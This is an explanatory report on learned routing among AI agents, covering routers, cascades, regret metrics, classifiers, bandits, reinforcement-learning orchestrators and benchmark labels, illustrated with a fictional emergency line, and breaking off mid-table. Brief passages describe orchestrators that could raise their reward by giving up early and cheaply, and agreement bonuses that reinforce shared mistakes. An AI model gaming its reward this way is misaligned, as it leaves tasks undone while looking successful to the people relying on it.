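# Learned routing among AI agents: how systems choose which agent handles a task, and what happens when they choose wrongly

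## Routers, agents and what counts as a wrong choice

Learned routing divides work among AI systems that have different strengths and running costs. A trained component, the router, receives each task and picks the system that will handle it. Developers use routers to save money, by keeping easy questions away from large, expensive models, and to get better answers, by sending each question to the model that is strongest on questions of that kind. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) treats the router as a layer separate from the models it chooses among. Because of this separation, the router can choose wrongly even when every model works as designed.

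Suppose an emergency telephone line uses three AI agents. The emergency agent questions callers about their symptoms and can send an ambulance. The records agent looks up files and sends forms, and the general agent answers everything else. A caller says she needs a copy of her hospital discharge form for her employer, and adds that her chest has been hurting since this morning. The router has to choose an agent from this message alone, and most of the message is about the form.

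The call is fictional, but a published experiment used a similar set-up. In *Neural Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, Agrawal and Nargund (2025) trained a router to choose among three simulated agents named EmergencyBot, DocumentBot and GeneralistBot. Each task was a randomly generated list of numbers representing the skills a job requires, so the experiment provides evidence about routing but not about patients.

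An agent here is an AI model together with its instructions, tools and data, able to carry out a task. *SkillOrchestra* (2026), a paper on coordinating agents, defines an agent as a model paired with the set of tools it may use. On that definition, one model can make two agents if only one copy has permission to dispatch ambulances. Some systems also count a human as an agent. A router chooses from an agent pool, which is heterogeneous when its agents differ in skill, cost or permissions. A router is learned when its developers fit the decision rule to data instead of writing it by hand. An orchestrator splits a task into steps and routes each step.

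The routing problem is older than language models. Rice's *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975) addressed how to choose an algorithm for a given problem when no algorithm is best for all problems. Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) called matching tasks to idle processors the "connection problem" and handled it through bidding. A manager announces a task, contractors submit bids, and the manager awards the contract. A contractor may then subcontract parts of the work.

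### Cascades, ensembles and mixtures of experts

People often also use "routing" for several other arrangements that put more than one model behind a single interface. A cascade, for example, tries a cheap model first and moves to a stronger one only if the first answer fails a quality check. This costs less than running every model, though *SWRouter* (2026) notes that one request can still take several calls. A router in the strict sense chooses a model before any answer exists. According to *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), a single-step router can choose any model in the pool but cannot change that choice afterwards, while an ordinary cascade can move to another model but cannot freely choose which one comes next. On the emergency line, a cascade would let the general agent answer first, and the chest pain would get proper attention only if the check found that answer inadequate.

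An ensemble gives the same task to several models in parallel and merges their outputs. *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (2025) describes this as more robust but slower and more costly. Merging also suits answers better than actions. A system can take a vote among three answers to a multiple-choice question, but it can't combine sending an ambulance with not sending one. The system in *ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) combines routing with merging by sending each question to a small subset of its agents and then merging their answers.

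Mixture-of-experts models route within a single network, where a small gating layer sends each fragment of text to a few internal blocks. Those blocks have no instructions, tools or permissions of their own, so this kind of routing has no equivalent of sending a task to the wrong agent.

### The choice as a formula

Write $R(A,q)$ for the reward when agent $A$ handles task $q$, meaning how good the result is, and $C(A,q)$ for what the work costs in money or time. A single-step router should pick

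$$A^*(q) = \arg\max_{A}\; \big(\mathbb{E}[R(A,q)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C(A,q)]\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of quality the operator will give up to save one unit of cost. The expectations are there because nobody knows the reward before the agent has done the work. Estimating it from the task alone is the part that a router has to learn.

A made-up example shows how $\lambda$ can change the assignment. Suppose the emergency agent has a 0.95 chance of handling the call well, the general agent 0.60 and the records agent 0.30, and the emergency agent costs 3 units while the others cost 1 each. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the scores are 0.80, 0.55 and 0.25, so the emergency agent gets the call. With $\lambda = 0.20$, they are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.10, so the router sends the chest-pain call to the general agent, even though its estimates are the same and perfectly accurate. The switch comes at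 $\lambda = 0.175$. A router can therefore make a bad assignment from accurate predictions if somebody has weighted the emergency agent's time too heavily, or written a reward that counts a missed heart attack and a late form as equal failures.

Orchestration repeats the choice at every step. *SkillOrchestra* gives the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) - \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{T} C(A_t, z_t)\Big]$$

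Here $\pi$ is the orchestrator's decision rule, $\tau$ is the sequence of steps, $A_t$ is the agent chosen at step $t$, and $z_t$ is that agent's output. In *SkillOrchestra*, the orchestrator chooses at each step what kind of operation to perform, such as searching the web or writing code, and then which agent performs it. With one step, one kind of operation and no tools, the objective reduces to the single-step rule.

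An orchestrator on the emergency line can address both the pain and the form by calling the emergency agent first and the records agent once the ambulance is on its way. But each choice depends on what the earlier steps pass on. If the first step summarizes the call as "caller wants discharge form", later choices can't take the pain into account. An error's cascade radius is the number of later steps it corrupts; the term is unrelated to the cheap-model-first cascades above. There is also only one reward for the whole sequence, so a low reward alone doesn't show which step went wrong.

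### Routing errors and agent errors

A routing error is the assignment of a task to one agent when another available agent would have done better. An agent error is a wrong result from an agent, whether or not that agent was the right choice. The two can occur separately or together, which gives four cases:

| Choice | Result | On the emergency line |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The emergency agent takes the call, asks about the pain and sends an ambulance. |
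| Right | Wrong | The emergency agent takes the call and puts the pain down to indigestion. |
| Wrong | Right | The general agent takes the call and gets an ambulance sent, some minutes later than the emergency agent would have. |
| Wrong | Wrong | The records agent takes the call and sends the form. Nobody deals with the pain. |

The records agent's form may be flawless, in which case an audit that checks each agent against its own job description would find no error by that agent.

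Some wrong results are not routing errors, because no agent in the pool could have done the task. Agents built on language models also give different results on repeated runs, so an agent that is a poor choice on average can still do well on a particular run. Whether choosing that agent counts as a routing error depends on whether the choice is judged by the agent's average performance or by the result of that run. Published work does both.

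A simulated contract review suggests that the choice of agent does not fully determine the result. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, ran the review 240 times, using ten different language models. In each run, an orchestrator assigned the contract to a legal, commercial or general AI reviewer. The decisive flaw was a clause on where data may be stored, which broke an internal policy that only the legal reviewer could look up. The orchestrator passed over that reviewer in 149 runs. On a scale that gives half credit for flagging the clause without identifying the policy conflict, the legal reviewer scored 84.1% when it got the contract and the generalist 35.4%. The legal reviewer therefore sometimes missed the conflict, and the generalist sometimes at least flagged the clause. Part of the gap in scores may reflect the models rather than the routing, since misrouting rates ranged from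 16.7% to 91.7% across models, and models that assign work well may also review contracts well.

Even when a system chooses the right agent, the task can still fail at the handoff. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents in office roles, found cases where one agent delegated work to another but left out what the second agent needed, such as the text of the article it was meant to handle. On the emergency line, this would be the emergency agent receiving only the words "medical form request". The fault then lies in the message, and one way to check this is to rerun the same agent with the full task.

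### Why a misrouted task can still look fine

When a call that mentions chest pain and requests a form is misrouted to the records agent, the system doesn't crash. The agent, a language model with a form-finding tool, gives a fluent and complete reply to the part it can handle, the form request. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes such failures as silent because the misrouted task still yields a plausible-looking response. *AgentRouter* (2025) sorts the agent errors in its question-answering tests into wrong content, wrong format, correct material mixed with irrelevant or contradictory details, and no answer at all. Software can detect a missing answer, and usually a badly formatted one, without knowing the correct answer. A misrouted call is more likely to produce wrong content or a correct answer to a less important question, and a format check catches neither.

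The wording of a task can also lead the router to choose wrongly. Chen and colleagues tested a router that matched keywords and surface labels on 26 hand-labelled tasks, each belonging to one of four routes. It chose correctly on all 16 tasks whose surface labels fitted the intent, but on none of the 10 whose surface labels were missing or misleading. Always choosing the same route would have been right on 20% of those 10. Chen and colleagues built them as a worst case, so the result doesn't show how often keyword routers fail in ordinary traffic, though a call that is mostly about a form and partly about chest pain is a case of the same kind.

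Delegation hides evidence from the agent that delegates. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared AI search systems in which one agent does everything with systems in which an orchestrator hands the searching to an executor. The orchestrator receives only the executor's final response, not the tool outputs behind it, so it cannot tell that a web page was blocked unless the executor mentions it. On questions where a site refused access, single agents still answered about 73% correctly, compared with 54% for systems that had to delegate and 52% for systems that could choose whether to. The paper suggests the lost visibility as a possible cause but does not isolate it. A later agent has the same problem and may build a well-formed continuation on a plausible but unsupported intermediate result. *Dittany* (2026) describes this pattern in its account of how multi-agent systems fail.

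### Measuring the choice

We can only tell that a choice was wrong if we know what the other agents would have done. In daily use only the chosen agent runs, so researchers run every agent on every test task in advance. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agent-as-a-Router* with eight language models and about 10,000 coding tasks. The result is a table with a reward $R_{ij}$ (quality minus weighted cost) for each task $i$ and model $j$. The standard measures all come from a table like this.

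The oracle choice on a task is the agent with the highest reward in that task's row, which a router would pick if it knew every agent's reward in advance. Selection accuracy is the share of tasks on which the router makes the oracle choice. Regret on task $i$ is the reward lost by picking a different agent, $\max_j R_{ij} - R_{i a_i}$, where $a_i$ is the router's pick. Cumulative regret is the sum over all tasks. The best single agent is the one whose column has the highest total, which is the reward from sending every task to that agent without a router.

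On 2,919 of the coding tasks, the oracle had an average performance score of 57.00. A language model acting as router, given only the task prompt, scored 41.41, so its average regret, ignoring cost, was about 15.6 points. The 43 points between the oracle and a perfect score are out of reach for any router choosing among those eight models. The oracle is also a slightly unfair standard because it picks the best agent after the results are known. It benefits from lucky successes that a router could not predict, so even a router with perfect estimates of every agent's chance of success would still have some regret.

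Routing can add at most the gap in performance between the best single agent and the oracle. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), this gap was 10.0 points on coding tasks, and across the paper's tasks it tended to widen with complexity. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports results for a simulated router that chose how to organise a group of models, not which model to use. The best fixed option earned an average reward of 0.669, the router 0.708 and the oracle 0.754. By the end of the run the router matched the oracle's choice 82% of the time, but over the whole run it captured a little under half of the available gain.

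A router can have much higher selection accuracy than a baseline and still produce worse results. Over 300 test tasks, the router that Agrawal and Nargund trained made the oracle choice 86.3% of the time. A baseline that always used one agent did so 5.7% of the time, which matches the 17 tasks on which GeneralistBot was the best choice. But the average quality of the results was 0.731 for the router and 0.751 for the baseline. If both figures use the same scoring scale, the router's misses must have lost, on average, more than seven times as much quality as the baseline's. Selection accuracy counts every miss equally, while regret measures how much quality each miss loses.

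In emergency medicine, under-triage means treating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means treating it as more urgent. Sending a caller with chest pain to the records agent is both a routing error and under-triage. Sending someone who only wants a form to the emergency agent is over-triage, and it uses up time that another caller may need. Triage errors and routing errors overlap only partly. The emergency agent can correctly receive the chest pain call and still misjudge the pain as minor, which is under-triage without a routing error. Sending a coding question to too weak a model is a routing error that has nothing to do with urgency. A test that asks one model to grade a case's urgency therefore measures triage rather than the choice among agents.

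A router can also escalate a call, passing it to a human or a safer default instead of an ordinary agent. Whether it escalates the right calls depends on its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often its choices are right. If a router reports 90% confidence on each of a hundred calls, about ninety should go to the right agent. If only sixty do, a rule that escalates every call below 80% confidence will let most of the bad assignments through.

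## How a router learns to choose

A router estimates how well each agent would do a task. It can base this estimate on a table of past results, the wording of the agents' descriptions, a running score for each agent, the reward at the end of a whole job, or notes that a language model reads before it decides. Each source leaves out some information, and the router's typical mistakes depend on what is missing.

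### Classifiers trained on past results

The most direct method uses a reward table, like the one described above, for a set of training tasks. The agent with the highest reward on task $i$ becomes the label, $y_i = \arg\max_j R_{ij}$, and a classifier learns to predict that label from the text of the task. The classifier outputs a probability $p_j$ for each agent, and the router picks the agent with the highest probability. Training minimizes the loss $-\log p_{y_i}$, which is small when the classifier gives the labelled agent a high probability.

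The label records which agent won but not by how much. Suppose the emergency, general and records agents would score 0.95, 0.94 and 0.05 on one call, and 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05 on another. Both calls are labeled "emergency agent", and on both the training loss depends only on the probability the router gives that agent. But choosing the general agent loses 0.01 on the first call and 0.85 on the second. Training on labels therefore pushes up selection accuracy, which can rise while results get worse, as it did for Agrawal and Nargund's router. Accuracy can also hide failures on rare cases. If 95 of every 100 training calls are about forms, a classifier that always answers "records agent" is right 95% of the time but wrong on every emergency.

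Developers can preserve the size of the reward differences between agents by training the router to predict every reward $R_{ij}$ and then choose the agent with the highest prediction. *CERA-MoA* (2026) sets out to compare both options with a third, in which the router estimates how familiar each agent is with a query. The agents in that system train alongside the router, so a table of results recorded before training no longer reflects how they perform.

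Some developers take the labels from another model's choices instead of measured results. *ACE-Router* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started with 627 software tools and used a language model to invent variants, bringing the total to 2,005. GPT-4o then wrote long conversations in which a simulated assistant uses the tools. Each tool the assistant called became a label, and the conversation up to that point became the input. This produced about 15,000 training examples without running any real tools, and the router learned to take the earlier conversation into account. On MCP-Universe, one of the two benchmarks that supplied the original 627 tools, it reached 53.4%, compared with 46.1% for the same model without the training. On MCP-Mark, which was not a source of those tools, it reached 60%, compared with 42%. The synthetic labels are therefore useful, but they record which tool GPT-4o would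 call, so a router trained on them will pick up GPT-4o's habits, including the bad ones.

A plain classifier also has a fixed list of outputs, one per agent, so it can't choose an agent that joined the pool after training. *HM-Router* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by treating each option, or route, as a model plus a harness, the software that manages the model's tool use. The router learns one representation for each model and one for each harness, plus a term for how well the two fit together on a given query. This term is based on a technique that writes a three-way table as a sum of products, $\sum_k q_k m_k h_k$, with one factor each for the query, the model and the harness. If the router has training results for model X in harness 1 and model Y in harness 2, it can estimate how well X would do in harness 2. The data cover 293 routes built from 73 models and 25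 harnesses. When the training outcomes of 90% of the routes were withheld, the router's normalized accuracy was 15.8 points higher if it could also choose those routes than if it was restricted to routes with recorded outcomes. The router still needs some recorded results for an entirely new model before it can estimate how that model would do in other harnesses.

### Matching descriptions as vectors

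A router can also do without recorded results. An encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, converts the task and each agent's description into vectors, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The router scores each agent by how closely its vector matches the task's, usually by taking the cosine of the angle between them or their dot product. If it needs probabilities, it can pass the scores $z_j$ through the softmax function:

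$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

When the caller asks for a discharge form and mentions chest pain at the end, most of the message is about paperwork, so the router might score the records agent 2.0, the general agent 1.0 and the emergency agent 0.1. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 66%, 24% and 10%. A router that picks the most probable agent sends the call to the records agent, but many routers pick at random according to these probabilities during training, which would send about one such call in ten to the emergency agent.

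These percentages depend only on the differences between the scores. If every score were 5 points lower, the result would still be 66%, 24% and 10%, even though no agent would match the task well. Rescaling the scores does change the percentages, because it changes the differences. Cosines of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.41 give a nearly even split of 37%, 33% and 30%, but if a developer first divides them by 0.1, a setting called the temperature, they give 66%, 24% and 10%. A figure of 66% is therefore weak evidence of how often the choice is right until somebody has checked it against results.

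*WorkflowOps* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds an absolute test. The system splits a task into subtasks and gives each one to the agent with the highest cosine. If even the best cosine falls below a threshold, the system treats this as a gap in the pool. A language model can then check whether an existing agent would do, and if none would, a language model writes a new one. The threshold lets the router detect that no agent in the pool is suitable, which softmax can't do. But the test doesn't establish that the new agent can do the work. The language model writes the agent from the requirement it is meant to meet, so the agent will probably match that requirement well whatever its skill.

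*WorkflowOps* also learns which agents tend to follow one another. It counts how often agent $j$ came directly after agent $i$ in past workflows and divides by the total number of handoffs from $i$. Cheng and colleagues started with about 65 synthetic workflows for their pool of 35 agents. Roughly 80% of the possible handoffs never occurred in these workflows, so the team uses the counts only as soft guidance. Since the history contains only successful workflows, a count of zero doesn't show whether a handoff failed or was never tried.

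Pure matching doesn't learn from results. The encoder learned from general text which phrases have similar meanings, so its score measures how similar descriptions are. Two agents with nearly the same description get nearly the same score, even if one is far better. Yao and colleagues make this criticism too. They add that matching usually ignores the conversation history and that, when developers do include it, the encoder must compress it into a fixed-length vector. In their tests, adding the history to the query raised one encoder's MCP-Universe score from 40.7% to 43.6% but lowered another's from 41.0% to 35.2%.

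A router can learn how to match jobs to agents. In *Learning What to Retain*, Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026) compare a vector for each agent's description with a vector for the current state of the job, including intermediate results that the system has kept. A softmax turns these matches into probabilities for choosing each agent. Training adjusts the vectors according to whether the final answer is right. The underlying text encoder stays fixed, so developers can add an agent by describing it, while the score also reflects which choices have worked.

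### Running averages and bandits

A router can also keep score while it works. Zhou and Chan update each agent's record in *ORCH* with an exponential moving average:

$$\mathrm{EMA}(t) = \alpha\, s(t) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{EMA}(t-1)$$

Here $s(t)$ is the latest observation and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old results lose weight. *ORCH* tracks four such averages per agent: correctness (1 or 0), response time, cost, and stability, which falls when the agent times out or returns a malformed answer. The router combines the four averages into one score per agent.

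A score of this kind can go stale. Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$, the emergency agent has an average of 0.90, and the general agent earns 0.60 on every call. A network fault makes the emergency agent fail twice, and its average drops to $0.8 \times 0.90 = 0.72$ and then to $0.8 \times 0.72 = 0.576$. The router now chooses the general agent. Even after the fault is fixed, the emergency agent gets no more calls, so no new $s(t)$ arrives and its average stays at 0.576. A single successful call would raise it to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.576 = 0.661$, above the general agent's 0.60. If the general agent's results varied, a bad run would eventually pull its average below 0.576 and the router would try the emergency agent again, but only after callers had received those bad results.

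*ORCH* avoids this problem in its default setting because all three agents answer every question, which keeps every average current. The averages then mainly help decide which agent splits up the question and which one merges the answers, so it is unsurprising that Zhou and Chan found only a small accuracy gain from them, which was not statistically significant. They also tried sending questions only to the two highest-scoring agents, which saves money but lets the third agent's record go out of date. The method also requires knowing whether each answer was right. Benchmarks come with an answer key, but the staff of an emergency line may learn days later, or never, that a caller had a heart attack.

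Bandit methods deal with stale scores by deliberately trying uncertain options. (The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler has to divide coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better.) Guan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Symphony-Coord*, describe each agent at each moment with a vector $x_j$, which contains its match to the task, current load, response time, past reputation and availability. The router picks the agent with the highest value of

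$$x_j^\top \hat\theta + \beta\sqrt{x_j^\top A^{-1} x_j}$$

The first term is the reward predicted with weights $\hat\theta$, which the router has learned from earlier tasks. The second is an exploration bonus. The matrix $A$ accumulates the vectors of past choices, so the bonus is large when $x_j$ is unlike any of those vectors.

In a simplified version with a separate estimate for each agent, the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{1+n}$, where $n$ is the number of tasks the agent has had. Suppose the emergency agent, with the estimate of 0.576 above, has had 3 tasks, and the general agent, with 0.60, has had 99. With $\beta = 0.5$, the bonuses are 0.25 and 0.05 and the totals are 0.826 and 0.65, so the router chooses the emergency agent. In *Symphony-Coord*, however, all agents share one set of weights, so a rarely used agent gets only a small bonus if its load, response time and other features are ordinary,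 even if the router knows little about that agent.

Exploration also can't reach agents that the router has already ruled out. To save time, *Symphony-Coord* first shortlists a few agents by description match, past success and recent reliability, and the bandit chooses only among those. Guan and colleagues state that their mathematical guarantee applies within the shortlist, and they account separately for the loss when the best agent isn't on it. Exploration is also risky because every trial is a real task. To test whether the general agent on an emergency line can handle chest pain, the router has to send it a caller with chest pain.

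*Symphony-Coord* updates its weights using a reward that combines valid completion, a bonus for agreeing with the system's majority vote, correctness if an answer key exists, and a penalty for slowness. Guan and colleagues warn that rewarding agreement can reinforce a mistake that several agents share, so they cap that bonus and suggest outside checks. The other parts have weaknesses too. Without an answer key, a records agent that quickly sends the right form to a caller with chest pain would earn a good reward, because it completed a valid action without delay.

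### Reinforcement learning on the final result

After every step, an orchestrator chooses the next agent, and nobody could specify the best choice for every intermediate state. Developers instead let the orchestrator complete whole runs, then adjust how it chooses based on the final answers. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator trained this way. Its input at each step is the task plus what the agents have produced so far. It assigns each agent a probability and draws one at random using those probabilities. That agent's output then becomes part of the input for the next choice. A run's score is 1 or 0 when the task has a known answer, or a grade in between for open-ended work, minus a penalty for computation.

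Dang and colleagues train with REINFORCE, a standard method that estimates in which direction to change the orchestrator's parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid S_t)\Big)\,R(\tau_n)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid S_t)$ is the probability of choosing agent $a_t$ in state $S_t$, and $R(\tau_n)$ is the reward of run $n$. The same $R$ multiplies every choice in the run. Training helped the system unevenly. With a mixed pool of small models, the average score rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and scores fell on two of the four benchmarks. When all the agents used the same small model, the average rose from 0.507 to 0.615.

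Sakana AI's Conductor writes the whole plan at once. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model to output up to five steps, each with an instruction, the worker assigned to it, and a list of the earlier results that worker may see. A plan scores 0 if software cannot read it, 0.5 if it is readable but leads to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. Training used 960 problems and 200 rounds of 256 samples. The half point helps the model learn to write usable plans early on, but every wrong answer from a readable plan gets the same score, whether the error is a missed heart attack or a wrong date on a form.

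Charging for computation creates another risk, because an orchestrator can improve its reward by giving up early and cheaply. Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, limit this with the reward

$$R(\tau) = b\,[(1-\alpha) + \alpha(1-\hat c)] + (1-b)\,S$$

where $b$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\hat c$ is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $S$ is a small reward, at most 0.10, for a properly formed plan. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.1$, a correct run earns between 0.9 and 1.0 however expensive it was, and a wrong run never earns more than 0.1. *GraphMAS* (2026), which trains a router to consult up to four specialist agents, likewise rewards saving calls only when the answer is correct. A plain difference between accuracy and cost gives no such protection. In MACA, the system from Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided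 Orchestration*, the task part of the reward has this plain form, so its behaviour depends more on how heavily the developer weights cost.

Training of this kind can also narrow the orchestrator's choices too much. *SkillOrchestra* describes "routing collapse", in which a trained orchestrator keeps calling one strong, expensive option even though better trade-offs are available. A plausible cause, similar to the stale average above, is that an agent that does well early gets chosen more often, so the orchestrator tries the others less and learns little more about them. Rajib and colleagues add a small reward for keeping the choices varied. Cui and colleagues hide the workers' names during training and reshuffle them for each run, so that the orchestrator can't learn to prefer a famous model. By contrast, MACA narrows the choices by removing agents whose descriptions match the task poorly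 before the orchestrator chooses. This saves tokens, but the orchestrator can't discover that one of the removed agents would have done well.

### Why credit for a single choice is hard to assign

Suppose the orchestrator on the emergency line calls the records agent first, then the emergency agent, then the general agent, and the ambulance arrives in time. The reward is 1, so REINFORCE makes all three choices more likely, including the unnecessary call to the records agent. In another run, the orchestrator correctly calls the emergency agent first, but that agent wrongly attributes the pain to indigestion, and the reward is 0. Many methods compare each run's reward with the average, and these would make the correct first choice less likely because of the agent's mistake.

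Random variation in the later steps makes this worse. Suppose starting with the emergency agent raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 60%, and the rest depends on what happens afterwards. With $n$ runs split evenly between the two ways of starting, the observed difference in success rates has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A true difference of 0.10 is therefore twice the standard error only after about 400 runs. Training can pool evidence across similar tasks, but rare situations, such as a form request with a symptom at the end, have few similar tasks to pool.

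Several of these systems use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes several runs of the same task and scores each one against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

This corrects for the difficulty of the task, since a success counts for more when the other runs failed. It doesn't separate good choices from bad ones within a run. Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate trivial differences, as Rajib and colleagues point out. If two of four runs succeed and two fail, the scores are $+1$ and $-1$. If all four succeed and their rewards after costs are 0.991, 0.990, 0.990 and 0.989, the cheapest run gets $+1.4$ and the most expensive $-1.4$. A cost difference of 0.002 then affects the router's training more than the difference between success and failure. Rajib and colleagues therefore subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard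 deviation.

Cui and colleagues score each turn separately. They give it a discounted share of the final reward, add small rewards for things like valid formatting or a repair, and compare the turn with matching turns in other runs of the same task. This gives more detailed feedback, but the small rewards don't measure whether the orchestrator chose the right agent.

A more direct approach changes one decision and runs the job again. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, do this with written plans that give each agent a duty, a capacity level (how strong a model it uses) and a list of the earlier outputs it receives. They alter one item, execute both versions, and compute

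$$\Delta R = R(\text{original plan}) - R(\text{edited plan})$$

Each edit removes an input, replaces a specific duty with a generic one, or lowers the model's capacity by one level, and only the edited item gets credit or blame for the resulting difference. These comparisons can show that a weaker model would have been enough, but they never include a stronger model than the plan requested. Each comparison also needs an extra run, and part of the difference may be due to chance. An emergency call with a real patient can't be rerun, so training a router for an emergency line this way would need simulated callers.

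In the spring of 2026, few methods yet assigned credit to individual decisions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed 84 works up to May 4 and tagged 23 as giving credit to whole agents, eight to the orchestrator and two to single messages. The survey found no method that explicitly trained the decision of when to stop. Rajib and colleagues have since trained a component that decides after each step whether to continue, but it learns from the same end-of-run reward as all the other choices.

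Imitation avoids some of the trial and error. *DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an orchestrator to copy 2,257 plans that a stronger model had produced and that had led to correct answers. A language model then checked the plans for coordination flaws, such as giving the checking agent the expected answer or dropping information a later agent needs. Only 712 of the 2,257 were used in the second round of training. If the language model's judgments were even roughly right, many correct answers came from plans that a router shouldn't copy, and a reward for correctness alone would have reinforced those plans. When the orchestrator had to use a plan on every question, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 88.1% after the second round. The paper notes that separating the effect of the selection from that of extra training requires a comparison with an equally large random subset. *EvoRouter*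 (October 2026) applies on-policy distillation to multi-agent routing. The model makes its own attempts and a teacher corrects them, so it also learns from states that a teacher's examples might never reach.

An orchestrator trained on one pool of agents may not be able to use a new agent well. Nielsen and colleagues addressed this by adding a second round of training, which paired each question with a random subset of the workers, so the Conductor had to plan with only those. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a product built on the Conductor and a related system, Trinity, and says the product can add new models as they appear. But training on changing subsets of known workers doesn't by itself teach an orchestrator what an unfamiliar worker is good at.

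### Routers that read before choosing

A language model can route tasks without being trained to do so if it is given useful information. The simplest form is a list of what each agent is supposed to do. *SkillOrchestra* replaces this list with a "skill handbook" compiled from records of earlier runs. The handbook contains advice on when to search, write code or answer; a list of more specific skills, with signs that a task needs them; and a profile of each agent, with its estimated success on each skill and its typical cost. The router first chooses one of these operations, then identifies the skills the step needs and picks the agent with the best balance of expected success and cost.

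Because the knowledge is in a document instead of the orchestrator's parameters, people can inspect it, and a different orchestrator can use it without retraining. *SkillOrchestra* reports a learning cost about 1/700 that of Router-R1 and 1/300 that of ToolOrchestra, two orchestrators trained by reinforcement learning. However, the orchestrator can still misidentify the skill a task needs. A handbook might correctly state that the records agent is best at finding forms and the emergency agent at assessing symptoms. If the orchestrator notices only the form request in the call and misses the chest pain, it will look up the wrong skill and choose the records agent. *SkillOrchestra* gives weaker orchestrators a handbook with broader skills, which are harder to confuse. But a category as broad as "patient request" would put the chest pain and the form in the same entry.

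*Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes BoundaryRouter, a system that uses past cases to choose between a language model that gives a single direct answer and a slower agent that can search and use tools. (This report counts both as agents.) Before deployment, both attempt the same small set of questions, and the system stores each question with the two answers and the time each took. When a new question arrives, the router retrieves the most similar stored cases and chooses by comparing their answers and times according to written rules.

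The memory contains no reference answers, so it is easy to build for a new service, but the router has to judge for itself which of the two stored answers was better. If a wrong answer looks convincing, the router can learn the wrong lesson and apply it to every similar question. The method also depends on familiar cases. With GPT-5 as the router, it scored 0.83 on the 87 questions already in memory and 0.81 on paraphrases of them, but 0.61 on new questions. The first two scores mostly show that the router can use a case it has already seen.

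### What the RouteBench labels reward

Wang and colleagues score routers on a benchmark called RouteBench, which assigns a correct choice to every question by a fixed rule:

1. If only one solver is right, choose that solver.
2. If both are right, choose the faster one.
3. If both are wrong, choose the agent, because it has "a higher chance of recovery through multi-step reasoning".

The first part of the rule is uncontroversial. Under the second part, if both answers are correct, the faster agent wins, however small the difference. If two agents on the emergency line both send an ambulance, but one takes thirty seconds longer because it asks about allergies and tells the caller to unlock the door, the faster one wins.

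The third part can reward a router for an answer that is wrong. The 87 questions include 30 from GAIA, a benchmark of research-style tasks, of which the direct model answered 3 correctly and the agent 16. If the labels come from the same runs, both solvers failed on at least 11 of the 30, because 27 failures and 14 failures must overlap by at least that many. All of these questions are labeled "agent", so a router that picks the agent is marked right and one that picks the direct model is marked wrong, although both answers are wrong. The agent also took much longer, averaging more than seven minutes per GAIA question compared with about nine seconds for the direct model. The cost-adjusted formula from the previous section would favor the direct model on these questions.

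The rule "when in doubt, use the agent" is reasonable here as a guide to average performance, because an agent that succeeds on 16 questions of this type is more likely to succeed on the next than a model that succeeds on 3. But the label then reflects a general belief about agents, and no result on that particular question supports it.

A router can match most labels even when many of the resulting answers are wrong. If it sent all 30 GAIA questions to the agent, it would match at least 27 labels (90%), but only 16 answers (53%) would be correct. RouteBench's main score partly guards against this by averaging four F1 scores, one for each combination of solver and question source. An F1 score combines the share of a router's picks for a solver that were right with the share of that solver's questions the router found, so a router that never picks the direct model scores zero on two of the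 four. However, this averaging also lets at most three GAIA questions determine a quarter of the score on this set, because the direct model answered only three correctly and no others can carry its label.

BoundaryRouter doesn't train on these labels. A classifier that did would learn to choose the faster solver when both are correct and the agent when both are wrong. It would never learn to recognize that neither solver is good enough, because the rule has no label for that case. On an emergency line, a call that both agents would mishandle should go to a human.

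### Data needs, new agents and severity of harm

The objectives described in this section measure correctness, agreement, time, money and formatting, but none has a separate term for how much harm a mistake does. Developers could build severity into the reward $R$, for example by penalizing a missed emergency a hundred times as heavily as a late form. Reinforcement learning and methods that predict rewards would then use it directly. A classifier trained only on which agent won would still not learn how much better that agent was, and description matching has no reward to change.

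| Design | Data it needs | Reaction to a new agent | Does severity of harm enter the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on past results | Results from every agent on every training task, or choices made by a stronger model | Cannot choose it before retraining; versions that split agents into parts need fewer new results | Only through the reward that decides the winner; the label then hides the margin |
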